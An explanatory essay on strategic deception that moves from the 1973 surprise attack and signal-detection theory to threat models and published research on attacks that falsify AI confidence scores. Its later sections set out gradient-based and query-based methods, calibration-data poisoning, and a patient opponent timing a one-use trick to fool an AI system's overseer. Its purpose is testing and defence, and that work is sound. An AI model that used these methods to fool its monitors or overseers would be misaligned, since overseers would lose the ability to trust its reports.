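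On 5 October, Elazar, the chief of staff, put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front line. For this, Even (2019), in *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*, credits him with a clear approach to managing risk. But the Commission concluded that he should have recommended a partial call-up at the start of the week and an extensive one on the Friday morning, even if the enemy's intentions were unclear. The army had not prepared a detailed plan for holding both fronts with regular forces alone, because it had counted on the promised warning.

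At about 4.30 a.m. on 6 October, Zeira reported, based on new intelligence, that war would begin at 6 p.m. The attack came at 2 p.m., which left Israel nine and a half hours to mobilise. The error in timing also disrupted the deployment of the regular troops, above all along the Suez Canal.

The Commission called for Elazar, Zeira and the head of intelligence research to be removed. It cleared Dayan of direct responsibility, finding that a minister could reasonably rely on the experts' joint assessment. It also praised the prime minister, Golda Meir, for ordering full mobilisation that morning. Many Israelis did not accept this division of blame. The Israel State Archives' *Introduction* to the cabinet records describes the political "earthquake" that followed, in which Meir resigned and the government fell.

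### Why false alarms make watchers demand more evidence

Signal detection theory, the study of how to tell a signal from noise, shows that false alarms lead even a careful, well-rested watcher to demand stronger evidence. People often call this the cry-wolf effect and treat it as a kind of fatigue, but it can happen without fatigue.

Suppose that a watcher can measure how much more likely today's evidence would be before an attack than on a quiet day. Call this number the evidence ratio. If correct decisions cost nothing, the watcher does best to raise the alarm when

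evidence ratio > (chance of no attack / chance of attack) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed attack)

The chances are the watcher's estimates before seeing today's evidence. If the chance of attack is 10% and a missed attack is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 9 × 1/9 = 1, so the watcher should raise the alarm as soon as the evidence even slightly favours an attack.

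False alarms can push up both factors. After several of them, the watcher may lower the estimated chance of an attack from 10% to 2%, which raises the required ratio to 49/9, or about 5.4. Each false alarm may also use up money and credibility. If the next one would do twice as much damage as before, the required ratio doubles. The table shows the consequences in a simple hypothetical case, where the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve and the curve for attacks lies two standard deviations above the curve for quiet days.

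| State of the watcher | Required evidence ratio | Attacks missed | False alarms on quiet days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any false alarms | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| Estimated chance of attack falls to 2% | 5.4 | 44% | 3% |
| A false alarm also costs twice as much | 10.9 | 58% | 1% |

The watcher's ability to tell an attack from noise is the same in all three rows, and so is the quality of the evidence, yet the watcher ends up missing more than half of the attacks. Someone who judged the watcher by the number of false alarms on quiet days would see steady improvement.

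Repeated exercises also make an attack harder to detect, because they make quiet days look like the eve of a war. Troops moving towards a border are much weaker evidence of attack if they move there every autumn than if they rarely do. If the exercises halve the distance between the two curves in the hypothetical case, even a watcher who still accepts a ratio of 1 will make each kind of error 31% of the time.

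Learning from false alarms in this way is sensible when nobody is causing them on purpose. If a smoke detector goes off whenever someone makes toast, the owner is right to stop running outside. But enemy commanders decide how many false alarms to cause and when to stop. Past alarms are then a poor guide to the next one, for the same reason that a conformal prediction set loses its guarantee when an opponent chooses the inputs.

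*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises: Pearl Harbor Revisited*, a decision-analysis paper, describes the analyst's problem in similar terms. An analyst who has seen some signs of an attack must either warn a leader now or wait to learn more. The choice depends on the signals, the prior probabilities, how fast the crisis is developing, and what the analyst thinks the leader prefers. An analyst who expects a leader to resent another false alarm therefore has a reason to wait, even if the evidence is no weaker.

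It is harder to say how often false alarms cause surprise in practice. Famous cases are a biased sample here too, because historians have less reason to look for false alarms before attacks that the defenders were ready for. For 1973, it is also hard to separate the effect of the spring alarm from that of the conception, which many analysts already believed. And exercises don't fool everyone: *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) gives Russia's preparations for its 2022 invasion of Ukraine as another case of an army disguising an attack as training, but the American government saw through the disguise and said publicly that an invasion was coming.

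A watcher could avoid the problem by refusing to raise the standard of evidence, but constant vigilance has its own drawbacks, as the political scientist Richard Betts has stressed. People who review an AI system's uncertain cases face the same pressure when an opponent fills their queue with correct answers.

### When to use a trick that works only once

Egypt could turn an exercise into an invasion only once, because Israel would then stop trusting its exercises. Britain similarly risked exposing its double agents whenever it used them to tell a lie big enough to matter. Deception planners have long advised saving such assets until the stakes are high enough, and Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, used a model to work out how high they should be. The model applies to anything that its owner risks revealing by using it, including a cracked code, a spy, a new weapon or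 a sudden break with routine.

The owner of the resource knows today's stakes but not tomorrow's. Using the resource now brings a gain that depends on today's stakes, while waiting keeps it available for a day when the stakes are higher. Axelrod proves that the best policy in this model is to wait until the stakes first reach a certain threshold and then use the resource.

Axelrod illustrates this with a die. The published figures fit a game that charges $3.50 for each roll and pays $3 per spot on the roll where the player stops. Stopping after the first roll earns $7 on average. Holding out for a three or better earns $8.25, the highest average possible, while holding out for a six loses $3 because the rolls cost more on average than the six pays.

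In a still simpler version, the stakes on each occasion are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the opponent can use the resource only once. A discount factor *d* says how much a gain on the next occasion is worth compared with the same gain now. It covers both impatience and the risk that the resource will stop working in the meantime. Let *V* be the value of holding the resource before the opponent knows the day's stakes. At the threshold *t*, acting and waiting are equally good, so

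t = dV

The stakes exceed *t* with probability 1 − *t*, and when they do they average (1 + *t*)/2. Otherwise the opponent waits and keeps something worth *t*. This gives

V = (1 − t)(1 + t)/2 + t × t = (1 + t²)/2

and therefore

t = d(1 + t²)/2

The solution between 0 and 1 is t = (1 − √(1 − d²))/d.

| Discount factor *d* | Threshold *t* | Occasions the opponent lets pass first, on average |
|---|---|---|
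| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 1.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.87 | 6.6 |
| 0.999 | 0.96 | 21.9 |

An opponent with a discount factor of 0.9 ignores nearly two-thirds of all occasions, and one with a factor of 0.99 ignores seven out of eight. On those occasions, the opponent behaves exactly as a harmless party would.

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) extends the model to secret ways of breaking into computers. In the paper, a resource's stealth is the probability that it will still work next time if its owner uses it now, and its persistence is the probability that it will still work if the owner leaves it alone. Low stealth, high persistence, and stakes that are usually small but occasionally enormous all favour waiting. For example, suppose a resource works only once, persistence is perfect and the discount rate is 0.9. Under the paper's formula, if the stakes are equally likely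 to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, the owner should act on a 5 or a 6. If they are equally likely to be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, the owner should wait for the 32.

Axelrod and Iliev's best-known case is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's nuclear enrichment plant at Natanz. It made some centrifuges run too fast in short bursts while keeping the control panel from showing the change, which gave the plant's operators false confidence in their machines. The worm escaped detection for 17 months. It relied on four previously unknown software flaws, any of which Iran might have closed by accident, so Axelrod and Iliev judge that its persistence was low and that its owners were right to use it quickly. This quick use fits their model, but they estimated the stakes, stealth and persistence after the event, and different estimates could have made the model fit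 many other outcomes. The model is more useful for working out what an opponent has reason to do than for predicting when the opponent will do it.

A defender can change those reasons by making hidden weaknesses less likely to last. Suppose an opponent with a discount factor of 0.99 learns that each unused weakness now has a 10% chance of disappearing before the next occasion, perhaps because the defender keeps replacing parts of the system. The opponent's effective discount factor falls to 0.89. The threshold drops from 0.87 to 0.61, and the value of the weakness falls from 0.88 to 0.69. The opponent will therefore strike sooner but gain less on average.

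One of the two warnings Axelrod drew from the original model is that better observation technology may increase the potential for surprise and deception. Ryan and Singer found that drones and satellites have made deception harder in Ukraine, which seems to contradict this warning. But a watcher who relies heavily on a new sensor also has more to lose when an opponent learns to fool it.

Leaders may also be most overconfident about predicting an opponent when the stakes become large. They have correctly predicted its behaviour on many ordinary days, when it had no reason to reveal what it could do.

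Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has found a trick, usable only once, that gives an AI system false confidence. Suppose also that this person would have a discount factor of 0.99. If a thousand cases with stakes below 0.87 pass without trouble, the overseer's estimate should stay at 10%, because a patient opponent would have left all of them alone. The estimate should fall to about 0.6% after just twenty quiet cases drawn from the full range of stakes, because a patient opponent would let all twenty pass only about 6% of the time.

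A company that has let software approve small invoices for a year knows little about what will happen when the software can approve large ones. The software's accuracy and calibration figures may be excellent, and they may still hold for honest invoices, but they contain almost no information about a forger who is waiting for the approval limit to rise.

Axelrod suggests that the writers of some treaties can avoid this trap by dividing a withdrawal or disarmament plan into stages with roughly equal stakes, so that neither side reaches a point where cheating suddenly becomes worthwhile. Equal stakes would not stop a forger, since Axelrod and Iliev find that a criminal whose payoff never varies should strike as soon and as often as possible. But limiting what any one approval can release removes the forger's reason to wait, and discovering the weakness through an early attempt on a small invoice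 costs much less than discovering it through a later attempt on a large one.

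## Setting out who could tamper with the signal, and where

A threat model is a written account of what an opponent wants, knows and can reach, and of what resources an attack would take. The threat model for the forger who is waiting for a higher approval limit can be short. The forger wants a false invoice paid, can submit any document, knows the document is false, and learns from a bank statement whether it passed. A hospital or an army needs a longer threat model because many more people can reach its systems, including the people who run them.

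### What the opponent wants and knows

Ledda and colleagues classify attacks on a confidence signal by the security property they damage. Overconfidence attacks create false confidence and harm integrity, because the overseer accepts answers that should have been checked. They do the most damage on wrong answers and on inputs unlike those in the training data. Underconfidence attacks create false doubt and harm availability, because people disregard answers that may be right.

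A wrong confidence score is harder to define than a wrong answer, because a single case isn't enough to determine what its score should have been. A tester can only check whether lower scores go with more errors over many cases, so Ledda and colleagues define a successful attack as one that breaks this correlation. A defender with one suspicious case will therefore rarely be able to prove tampering from the score alone.

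The two harms can also run together, because an attack on availability becomes an attack on integrity once overloaded reviewers let errors through.

A threat model should record whether the attacker knows which answers are right, because this changes how many errors the attacker can get past the gate. In the thousand-case example, the gate deferred 150 cases, and 80 of those answers were wrong. Suppose an attacker can raise the scores of any 50 cases above the threshold. If the attacker picks them at random from the whole thousand, about 4 more errors get through. If the attacker can see which cases the gate defers, but not which answers are wrong, about 27 more get through. An attacker who also knows which answers are wrong can get 50 more errors through.

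Creating false doubt requires much less knowledge. An attacker who lowers the scores of 50 randomly chosen cases adds about 42 of them to the review queue, nearly all with correct answers.

People who make the input, such as a forger or an army that puts out decoys, usually know the truth about it. An intruder in a hospital's image store probably doesn't know which scans show cancer, and so may find it easier to spread doubt than to hide particular tumours.

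The threat model should also state whether the attacker is an outsider or the system's own operator. Passwords and access controls can stop outsiders, but the operator holds the passwords, sets the threshold and chooses which figures an auditor sees. The lender that used low confidence to wear down unwanted applicants is an example of an operator as attacker. A regulator's threat model should include the operator, though a company protecting its own system may leave itself out.

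### Six places to tamper

The table follows the chain from input to action. The costs are rough and will differ between systems.

| Point in the chain | Who could reach it | What they need to know | Cost to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors and inputs | Anyone who submits a document or whom the sensors observe | How the input looks to the model; for very small changes, the model itself or a good copy | Low for documents, higher for physical decoys |
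| Stored or retrieved data | Anyone who can publish where the system searches; staff and suppliers who can edit its records | Which sources the system uses | Low on the open web, high for a closed database |
| Training | Data suppliers, publishers of pre-trained models, people who post material that developers collect | What the developer will collect, perhaps years ahead | Low per item, but slow and uncertain |
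| Score | Staff, software suppliers, intruders | How the software computes and calibrates the score | High |
| Display | Staff, interface designers, intruders | How overseers read numbers, colours and phrases | High |
| Rules for action | Managers; outsiders who flood the queue or complain about delays | The threshold and the reviewers' capacity | Low if flooding is easy |

Adversaries can attack the early points without breaking in. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025), by Peter W. Singer and Tye Graham, describes how the Chinese military plans to attack an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power together. Coatings and emitters can make one vehicle resemble another to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and can imitate the other's engine vibration. Electromagnetic noise can tie up the enemy's computers and slow its decisions. These disguises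 mainly threaten integrity, while the noise mainly threatens availability.

Tampering with stored data or training is harder for the overseer to see. INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, points out that propaganda works only on people who read it, whereas poisoned data can affect users who never see the original manipulation but later encounter its effects in a search result or a recommendation. According to *Year Ahead 2026*, from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, civilian and military organisations mix, reuse and share datasets, so poison meant for one system can spread to others. A hospital may therefore have to consider adversaries who are not targeting hospitals.

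An attacker can also tamper with the data that the operator uses to calibrate a confidence signal. Suppose an operator uses 1,000 cases to set the cut-off for a conformal prediction set, which is a list of possible answers, so that the list would leave out the right answer in the 100 worst-fitting cases. Without touching the model, an attacker changes the recorded answers in 50 other cases, or 5% of the data, so that they fit worse than all the rest. These 50 cases now make up half of the worst-fitting 100, so the cut-off loosens and the list keeps the right answer in about 95% of unaltered cases instead of 90%. Every list the system then produces is at least as long as before, and many are longer, which makes the system look less certain.

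### Why not simply change the answer?

An attacker who can alter the input is sometimes better off changing the answer and ignoring the confidence signal. Tampering with the score is pointless if nobody uses it, and a forger who wants software to read a bill for $14,000 as $94,000 has to change the answer.

But a confidence gate will send a $94,000 figure with a low score to a clerk, so this forger must also keep the score high. Doing both is harder than moving the score alone. Ledda and colleagues found that as they altered an image to push the system towards a wrong answer, its uncertainty rose at first and fell again only after the answer had changed. Attacks that ignored whether the answer was right were generally better at lowering uncertainty.

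Many attackers don't need to change the model's answer. The model may already be wrong, like the crowd counter in bad light, and the attacker then only needs to raise its low confidence. An attacker who wants to waste a doctor's time can leave every diagnosis correct and lower the confidence scores. Leaving the answers alone also hides the attack from routine accuracy checks. The threat model should therefore include attacks on the score alone and attacks on the answer and score together.

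### What carries over from human deception

Feedback matters as much to a forger as it did to the British planners who read German messages. The forger gets some by seeing which invoices a company pays. If the software also shows the score for each submission, a forger who can adjust that score finely can locate the threshold to within 0.01 in seven attempts, by halving the remaining range each time.

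Adversaries can also still deceive by reinforcing expectations. A model's scores depend on its training data, so a decoy that looks like a typical gun should get a higher score than an odd-looking one. Overseers have expectations too, and few people question a high score on the answer they were expecting.

Channels that only seem independent may be an even bigger problem for machines than for the Germans who relied on Garbo and other double agents. CEPA's *How to Make AI Tell the Truth* reports that one Russian network published more than six million coordinated articles in a single year, and argues that AI systems learn in training to treat frequently repeated claims as more credible. If a system's confidence rises with each document that agrees, one author with many websites can raise it. Checking the answer with a second model helps little if that model searches the same pages.

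Other parts of the problem have no precedent in human deception. An attacker may be able to practise on a copy of the target model, whereas the planners of Fortitude could not test their deception on the German high command beforehand. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, warns that adversaries can extract the logic of the public models that military systems rely on without breaching the Pentagon. An attacker with a good copy can test thousands of changes offline without alerting the defender. In one set of tests, Ledda and colleagues altered each image in 150 steps, with 30 runs of the network per step, for a total of 4,500 runs per image. However, they had full access to the models they attacked, and they left the question of whether such attacks carry over from one model to another for later work.

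Their changes were also too small to see, at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels in any pixel. Deceiving a person, as with the German generals and Calais, takes a plausible story. These changes contain no story, so an overseer who looks for implausible details won't find any. However, making them requires control over individual pixels, which an attacker who paints a truck or prints a page doesn't have, so physical attacks on AI are closer to traditional decoys.

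Unless someone retrains it, a model will give the same input much the same score every time, so an attacker can keep reusing a successful trick until a person notices. The German controllers of the double agent Garbo, by contrast, could have begun to doubt him.

### What opponents have done and what people expect them to do

Singer and Graham describe the clearest reported case, a Chinese exercise at Zhurihe in the Gobi Desert. The Red force set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real units. The Blue force's sensors and AI-assisted targeting mistook these for real units, and Blue gave away its own positions by opening fire. Blue had lost more than half of its fire units by the time the controllers called a halt. The deception meets Daniel and colleagues' test, because Blue acted on the false belief in a way that helped Red. But this was an exercise, and Singer and Graham don't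 mention how confident Blue's system was.

Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, argue that armies can now corrupt the masses of data that AI analysis depends on, a new strategy that could also matter greatly for civilian uses of data. They report that the US military has used a system called Maven for targeting decisions in the conflict with Iran, that Russia, China and Israel are adopting similar tools, and that Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases. These reports show that opponents have good reason to corrupt such data, but not that anyone has done so.

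Much of the rest consists of warnings or intentions. In Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, says that attacks on military data by AI agents "are coming". Bradley also says that fake content is already undermining leaders' confidence in digital information generally, which is a kind of false doubt. In Breaking Defense's earlier *‘Poisoned’ data could wreck AIs in wartime, warns Army software acquisition chief*, Jennifer Swanson, who then held that post, calls any commercial language model that learns from the internet "poisoned today", but does not think that the Army's own data is. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* discusses a proposal for the United States to covertly degrade its adversaries' AI, and predicts that they will try the same.

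Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, predicted that AI would help those who hide more than those who search. They imagined "fog of war machines", automated planners that would carry out ambiguity-increasing deception on a large scale, using decoys and false signals to create scenes that neither people nor software could interpret. Ryan and Singer's research in Ukraine supports their prediction only in part, since deception has become harder there overall.

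None of these accounts describes an adversary who changed a deployed system's confidence score without changing its answers. The case for expecting such an attack rests on laboratory attacks, stated military plans and the history of human deception. Threat modelers should mark each entry as something that has happened, something researchers have demonstrated, or a forecast.

### Can AI prevent strategic surprise?

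In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2026), Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, accepts that AI will improve planning and short-term political forecasts but argues that it will not eliminate strategic surprise. An AI system could have read every report that Israel's analysts explained away in 1973, and it would have had no reputation to protect, but Brenner doubts that this would be enough to prevent such a surprise.

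Brenner (2026) argues in *Myth of the AI Oracle* that governments often lack the information they need, especially about closed countries such as North Korea, and that opponents corrupt some of what they do have. Past data can also mislead. Brenner's example is from 1962, when the United States did not fly its U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had not placed offensive missiles there, because it had never done anything like that before. Brenner thinks a system trained only on historical data is inclined to make the same mistake.

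A better forecast doesn't help a leader whose mind is closed. Governments also react to each other's moves, so acting on a forecast can change what happens, which isn't true of the weather. Brenner expects rival AI systems within a government to disagree, and thinks surprise would become more likely if they ever agreed.

*Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) argues for investing in AI to warn of geopolitical crises. In April 2025 it found no system that could reliably predict them, but it says AI can be useful without predicting the exact moment of an attack. AI could track many more signs of risk than analysts can, and quickly set out what might happen after a shock. Even a slightly earlier alert would give leaders more time. The paper's examples are Raven Sentry, an American system that predicted Taliban attacks, and the company Rhombus Power, which reportedly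 predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Two successes with no count of false alarms or missed attacks are weak evidence, for the same reason that collections of famous deceptions are.

Despite their titles, both sides want analysts to use AI, and neither would leave the judgment to it. They differ over how much a large investment in data could achieve. Brenner's points about missing and corrupted data are the hardest to answer, because a more capable model can't use data that nobody has collected. The Cuban example is less convincing as an argument against AI, since human analysts made that mistake without AI. Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest that AI could generate scenarios that analysts hadn't considered, which might have helped in 1962.

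Balakrishnan and colleagues also suggest testing whether a model could have foreseen Pearl Harbor or the attacks of 11 September 2001 from the information available beforehand. This test is too easy because a language model's training data probably includes accounts of both attacks. More importantly, neither Japan nor al-Qaeda was trying to fool that model. A warning system could pass the test with well-calibrated probabilities and still report a low chance of war when an opponent has studied what lowers its estimate. Balakrishnan and colleagues themselves call detecting hidden, poisoned or corrupted data a critical technical challenge.

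### A threat model for a targeting system

Military decision-support systems analyze large amounts of data and recommend actions to commanders. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that they can contribute to misidentified targets and unintended escalation even when a human is formally in control. The hypothetical system below searches drone images for enemy artillery and gives each find a confidence score. It sends finds scored above 90% straight to the officer who plans artillery fire, and the rest to image analysts.

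| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who is the opponent? | The enemy's artillery force, with technical support from its government |
| What does it want? | False confidence in decoys, so that the officer wastes shells and reveals positions; false doubt about real guns, so that analysts clear them too late |
| Does it know which answers are right? | Yes, for all its own guns and decoys |
| What does it know about the model? | Little directly, but it can try out decoys on a similar public model |
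| What can it reach? | The scene in front of the camera; with more effort, the video link, map data or public images used in training |
| What feedback does it get? | It sees within minutes which objects the shells hit |
| What does an attack cost? | Decoys, and crews to move them; much more for a break-in |
| Could the operator be the attacker? | Yes: a unit under pressure to report more targets could lower the threshold |
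| What is the evidence? | An exercise for decoys, laboratory tests for pixel changes, forecasts for attacks by AI agents |

Suppose that 95% of the finds above the 90% threshold were real guns when the army tested the system on terrain without decoys. The enemy then deploys 20 guns and 40 decoys, and the system scores 18 of the guns and 30 of the decoys above 90%. Only 18 of the 48 finds that reach the officer, or 37.5%, are real. The analysts see only the other 10 decoys, so even a perfect review of the deferred cases would miss the 30 that reached the officer. The enemy can do this without touching the software, because changing what the camera sees also changes the conditions under which the score was accurate.

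The army should test decoys first, because they are the easiest method for the enemy to use and an exercise has already shown that they can work. Changes to single pixels can wait unless the enemy can break into the video link. Singer and Graham report that Chinese military writers want deception scenarios in simulations and war games, so that officers practise overruling bad advice from AI and instructors can ask them why they did. The army in this example could add its own decoys to the acceptance trials, count how many score above 90%, and see whether the officer fires on them.

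## Testing confidence scores in image models

A decoy trial changes the scene in front of the camera. An attacker who can alter the image file can instead try an answer-preserving attack, which shifts the pixel values slightly to change the confidence score but not the model's answer. A tester has to attempt this attack on a particular system to find out whether it works there.

### How the test works

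The tester can start from the search problem that Ledda and colleagues set out and add one condition. Let *x* be the original image, *d* the change to its pixel values, and *U* the system's uncertainty, which can be one minus the confidence score. The tester looks for the *d* that makes

U(x + d) as small as possible (false confidence) or as large as possible (false doubt),

subject to

|d| ≤ ε for every pixel value, and answer(x + d) = answer(x).

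Here ε is the perturbation budget. An ordinary image file stores the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. With a common budget of 8/255, a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

The usual search method is projected gradient descent. Software calculates, for each pixel value, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the score. The tester nudges every value in the useful direction, pulls back any that has moved beyond the budget, then recalculates and repeats, often for dozens of steps. The tester then keeps the image that moved the score furthest without changing the answer.

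Tiny changes add up because there are so many of them. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. Suppose shifting each value by one brightness level can widen the gap between the top two logits by one-millionth. Shifting them all by 8 levels then widens the gap by 1.2. In the two-class example with logits of 2 and 0, this raises the confidence score from 0.88 to 0.96.

The tester should save the altered image as an ordinary file and run the system on it again, because rounding to whole brightness levels can erase the effect or change the answer. Repeating the search in both directions, on cases with known answers, shows how much an attacker could damage the ranking. Random noise of the same size is a useful control. If it does as much damage, the score is unstable and unreliable even without an attack.

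### From detecting attacks to attacking confidence

Researchers first studied uncertainty under attack because they hoped it would help detect attacks. In an ordinary adversarial attack, someone alters an image slightly so that the model gives a wrong answer. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) proposed detecting such images with Monte Carlo dropout, which measures how much repeated runs of the network disagree. The runs disagreed more about altered images than about normal ones. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a threshold on this disagreement caught 96% of the attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

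Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, then built an attack that changed the model's answer while lowering the disagreement that the dropout detector measures. The attack evaded the detector 98% of the time, although it needed much larger changes to the image. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detection methods in all and defeated every one. The dropout detector had worked only against attackers who were not trying to evade it, so a fair test of a confidence score has to use an attack aimed at that score.

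An attacker can make a confidence score less reliable without targeting it. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) examined a family of models designed to report their own uncertainty. Attacks aimed only at the models' answers also made the reported uncertainty an unreliable guide to which answers were wrong.

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack that disrupts how a classifier ranks its answers by confidence without changing the answers themselves. A classifier is least confident about images near a decision boundary, where a small change to the image would change the predicted class. The attack moves correctly classified images towards the boundary without crossing it, and moves misclassified ones away from it. It alters each image in a single step, and halves the step whenever the answer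 changes.

The paper tests the attack on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A classifier called EfficientNet labels about 78% of them correctly, and the attack did not change that figure. But when the attack could change pixel values by little more than one brightness level out of 255, nearly all of the classifier's 20% most confident answers were wrong. Only about 22% of all its answers were wrong, so most of its errors were now among its most confident answers. The paper also reports damage from changes a tenth of that size, which are too small for an ordinary image file to store.

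The attack also worked without access to the target's internals. Galil and El-Yaniv prepared the images using ten networks of the ResNet50 design and used only the target's answers. At the same budget, the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all possible thresholds, rose from 7.0% to 43.7% when the target was another ResNet50, but only from 6.9% to 18.5% when it was an EfficientNet. An attacker therefore gains a lot from knowing the target's design.

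This attacker also has to know which answers are right. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest using a more accurate model as a guide, or ignoring whether the answers are right. In the second case, someone who wanted to bankrupt a lender could raise the model's confidence whenever it recommends approving a loan and lower it whenever it recommends refusing one.

Ledda and colleagues (2023) attacked deep ensembles and networks that use Monte Carlo dropout. One of their attacks searches directly for pixel changes that shrink the variance of the outputs. Another, which worked better, finds the class with the highest average score across the ensemble members or dropout runs and pushes every output towards it. Neither attack requires knowing the image's correct label.

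In one test, Ledda and colleagues mixed 600 images of the kinds the network was trained to recognize with 900 of unfamiliar kinds. Without an attack, the uncertainty measure was reasonably good at rejecting the unfamiliar images first. After the attack changed the unfamiliar images by up to 8/255, the system began rejecting the familiar ones first. Ledda and colleagues tested only attacks that create false confidence and left attacks that create false doubt for later work.

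In 2021, Galil and El-Yaniv found that even a small deep ensemble was harder to attack than a single network, and that larger ensembles were harder still. But in 2023, Ledda and colleagues found that ensembles of five networks were the least robust of the methods they tried. They compared ensembles mainly with dropout rather than with single networks, and used an attack with many steps instead of one. An ensemble may still be better than a single network, but the 2023 results are a good reason to test one before relying on it.

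### False doubt is cheaper to create

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, tested both directions. They also tested a combined attack, which makes a model as confident as possible when it is wrong and as doubtful as possible when it is right. In theory, this can raise ECE to

1 − q/K

where q is the model's accuracy and K the number of classes. The wrong answers, a share 1 − q of the total, have a confidence of 1 and an accuracy of 0, so their gap is 1. The lowest possible confidence in a top answer is 1/K, so the right answers, a share q, have a gap of 1 − 1/K. The weighted average of the two gaps is 1 − q/K. For a model that is 88% accurate on 100 classes, the limit is 0.99.

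The main attack needs only the model's output probabilities. It tries changes to the image and keeps those that move the confidence in the desired direction without changing the answer. On a standard 100-class photograph test, the attack raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of a ResNet50 with 88% accuracy from 0.05 to 0.61, using an average of 73 queries per image.

A ResNet50 classified German traffic signs with 97% accuracy. The false doubt attack cut its average confidence from 98% to 59% and raised ECE from 0.02 to 0.40. The false confidence attack raised average confidence to 99.8%, but ECE only reached 0.03. Most of the answers were right, so average confidence stayed close to accuracy, and ECE alone would hardly reveal the attack.

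False doubt also took fewer queries to create. Starting from photographs with about 90% confidence, Obadinma and colleagues needed 8.5 queries on average to lower the score by about ten points and 36.5 to raise it by about nine. Part of this difference comes from the softmax scale. With two classes, going from 90% to 80% narrows the logit gap by 0.8, while going from 90% to 99% widens it by 2.4. But an attacker who has to cross a fixed threshold still needs the extra queries to raise the score, and scores that start close to 100% are harder to raise further.

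Standard attack detectors often missed these changes. One detector separated ordinary adversarial images from clean ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all three datasets. It scored only 0.50 to 0.52 on the query-based false-confidence attacks, about the same as random guessing, but 0.94 or more when the attacker used gradients to create false confidence. A detector's performance against one attack is therefore a poor guide to its performance against another.

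### Seven ways of reading confidence

These experiments used classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. A vision-language model instead takes an image and a question and writes an answer in words. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could shift such a model's confidence without changing a single character of its answer.

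They used four open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters (InternVL3.5-2B, Molmo2-4B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Gemma-3-12B) and three sets of questions about pictures (GQA, VQAv2 and POPE, whose questions call for a yes or a no). For each of the 12 combinations, they drew 1,000 cases, half of which the model had answered correctly. They read confidence in seven ways:

- the probability that the model gave to the words of its answer
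- a probe on the model's internal activations at the end of the question
- a similar probe at the end of the answer
- a measure of how stable the answer is when someone disturbs the activations
- a variant of that measure that is easier to attack with gradients
- a combination of the individual readings
- a probe tied to the particular answer

Seven readings in each of 12 combinations make 84 profiles. For each case, the researchers ran projected gradient descent in both directions with a budget of 8/255. They saved the result as an ordinary image, had the model answer again, and compared the two answers byte by byte. In the main runs, 11,959 of 12,000 cases passed this check, and the researchers excluded the other 41. When they found no useful change for a case, they kept its original score, which lowers the measured damage.

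An attacker who knew which answers were right pushed AUROC below 0.5 in 83 of the 84 profiles. In most profiles it fell almost to zero, so nearly every wrong answer had a higher score than nearly every right one. For each model, the table gives the range over the three sets of questions. The first two columns of figures are medians over the seven readings. The last is a median over the two probes on which the researchers tested an attacker who didn't know which answers were right.

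| Model | No attack | Attacker knows which answers are right | Attacker does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-2B | 0.724–0.797 | 0.000–0.016 | 0.291–0.391 |
| Molmo2-4B | 0.780–0.795 | 0.000–0.039 | 0.287–0.367 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.745–0.828 | 0.000–0.020 | 0.304–0.354 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.733–0.774 | 0.008–0.086 | 0.362–0.435 |

Scores with an AUROC near zero still contain information, since an overseer could in principle reverse their ranking. To do that safely, the overseer would have to know which images someone had altered.

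The exception was the answer-specific probe for Molmo on the yes-or-no questions, with an AUROC of 0.520. The researchers explain it by splitting the pairs that AUROC compares, each made up of one right and one wrong answer. In some pairs both answers have the same text, such as "yes", and in others the texts differ. If *w* is the share of pairs with the same text, then

AUROC = w × AUROC(same text) + (1 − w) × AUROC(different text)

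For Molmo this gives 0.525 × 0.567 + 0.475 × 0.467 = 0.520. The attack could not push the scores of Molmo's identical answers far enough to mix them up, and pairs of identical answers made up about half of all pairs. For InternVL on the same questions, *w* was about the same, but the AUROC for identical answers fell to 0.002. Still, Molmo's result is hardly a success for the defender, because its margin of error includes 0.5.

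### Attackers who do not know the right answers

The researchers simulated an attacker who does not know which answers are right and guesses from the model's original confidence, lowering high scores and raising low ones. This pushed the AUROC of both probes below 0.5 in all 12 combinations, to between 0.26 and 0.46. Completely reversing a signal with an AUROC of 0.80 would give 0.20, so this attacker can push the AUROC lower when the original signal is more informative.

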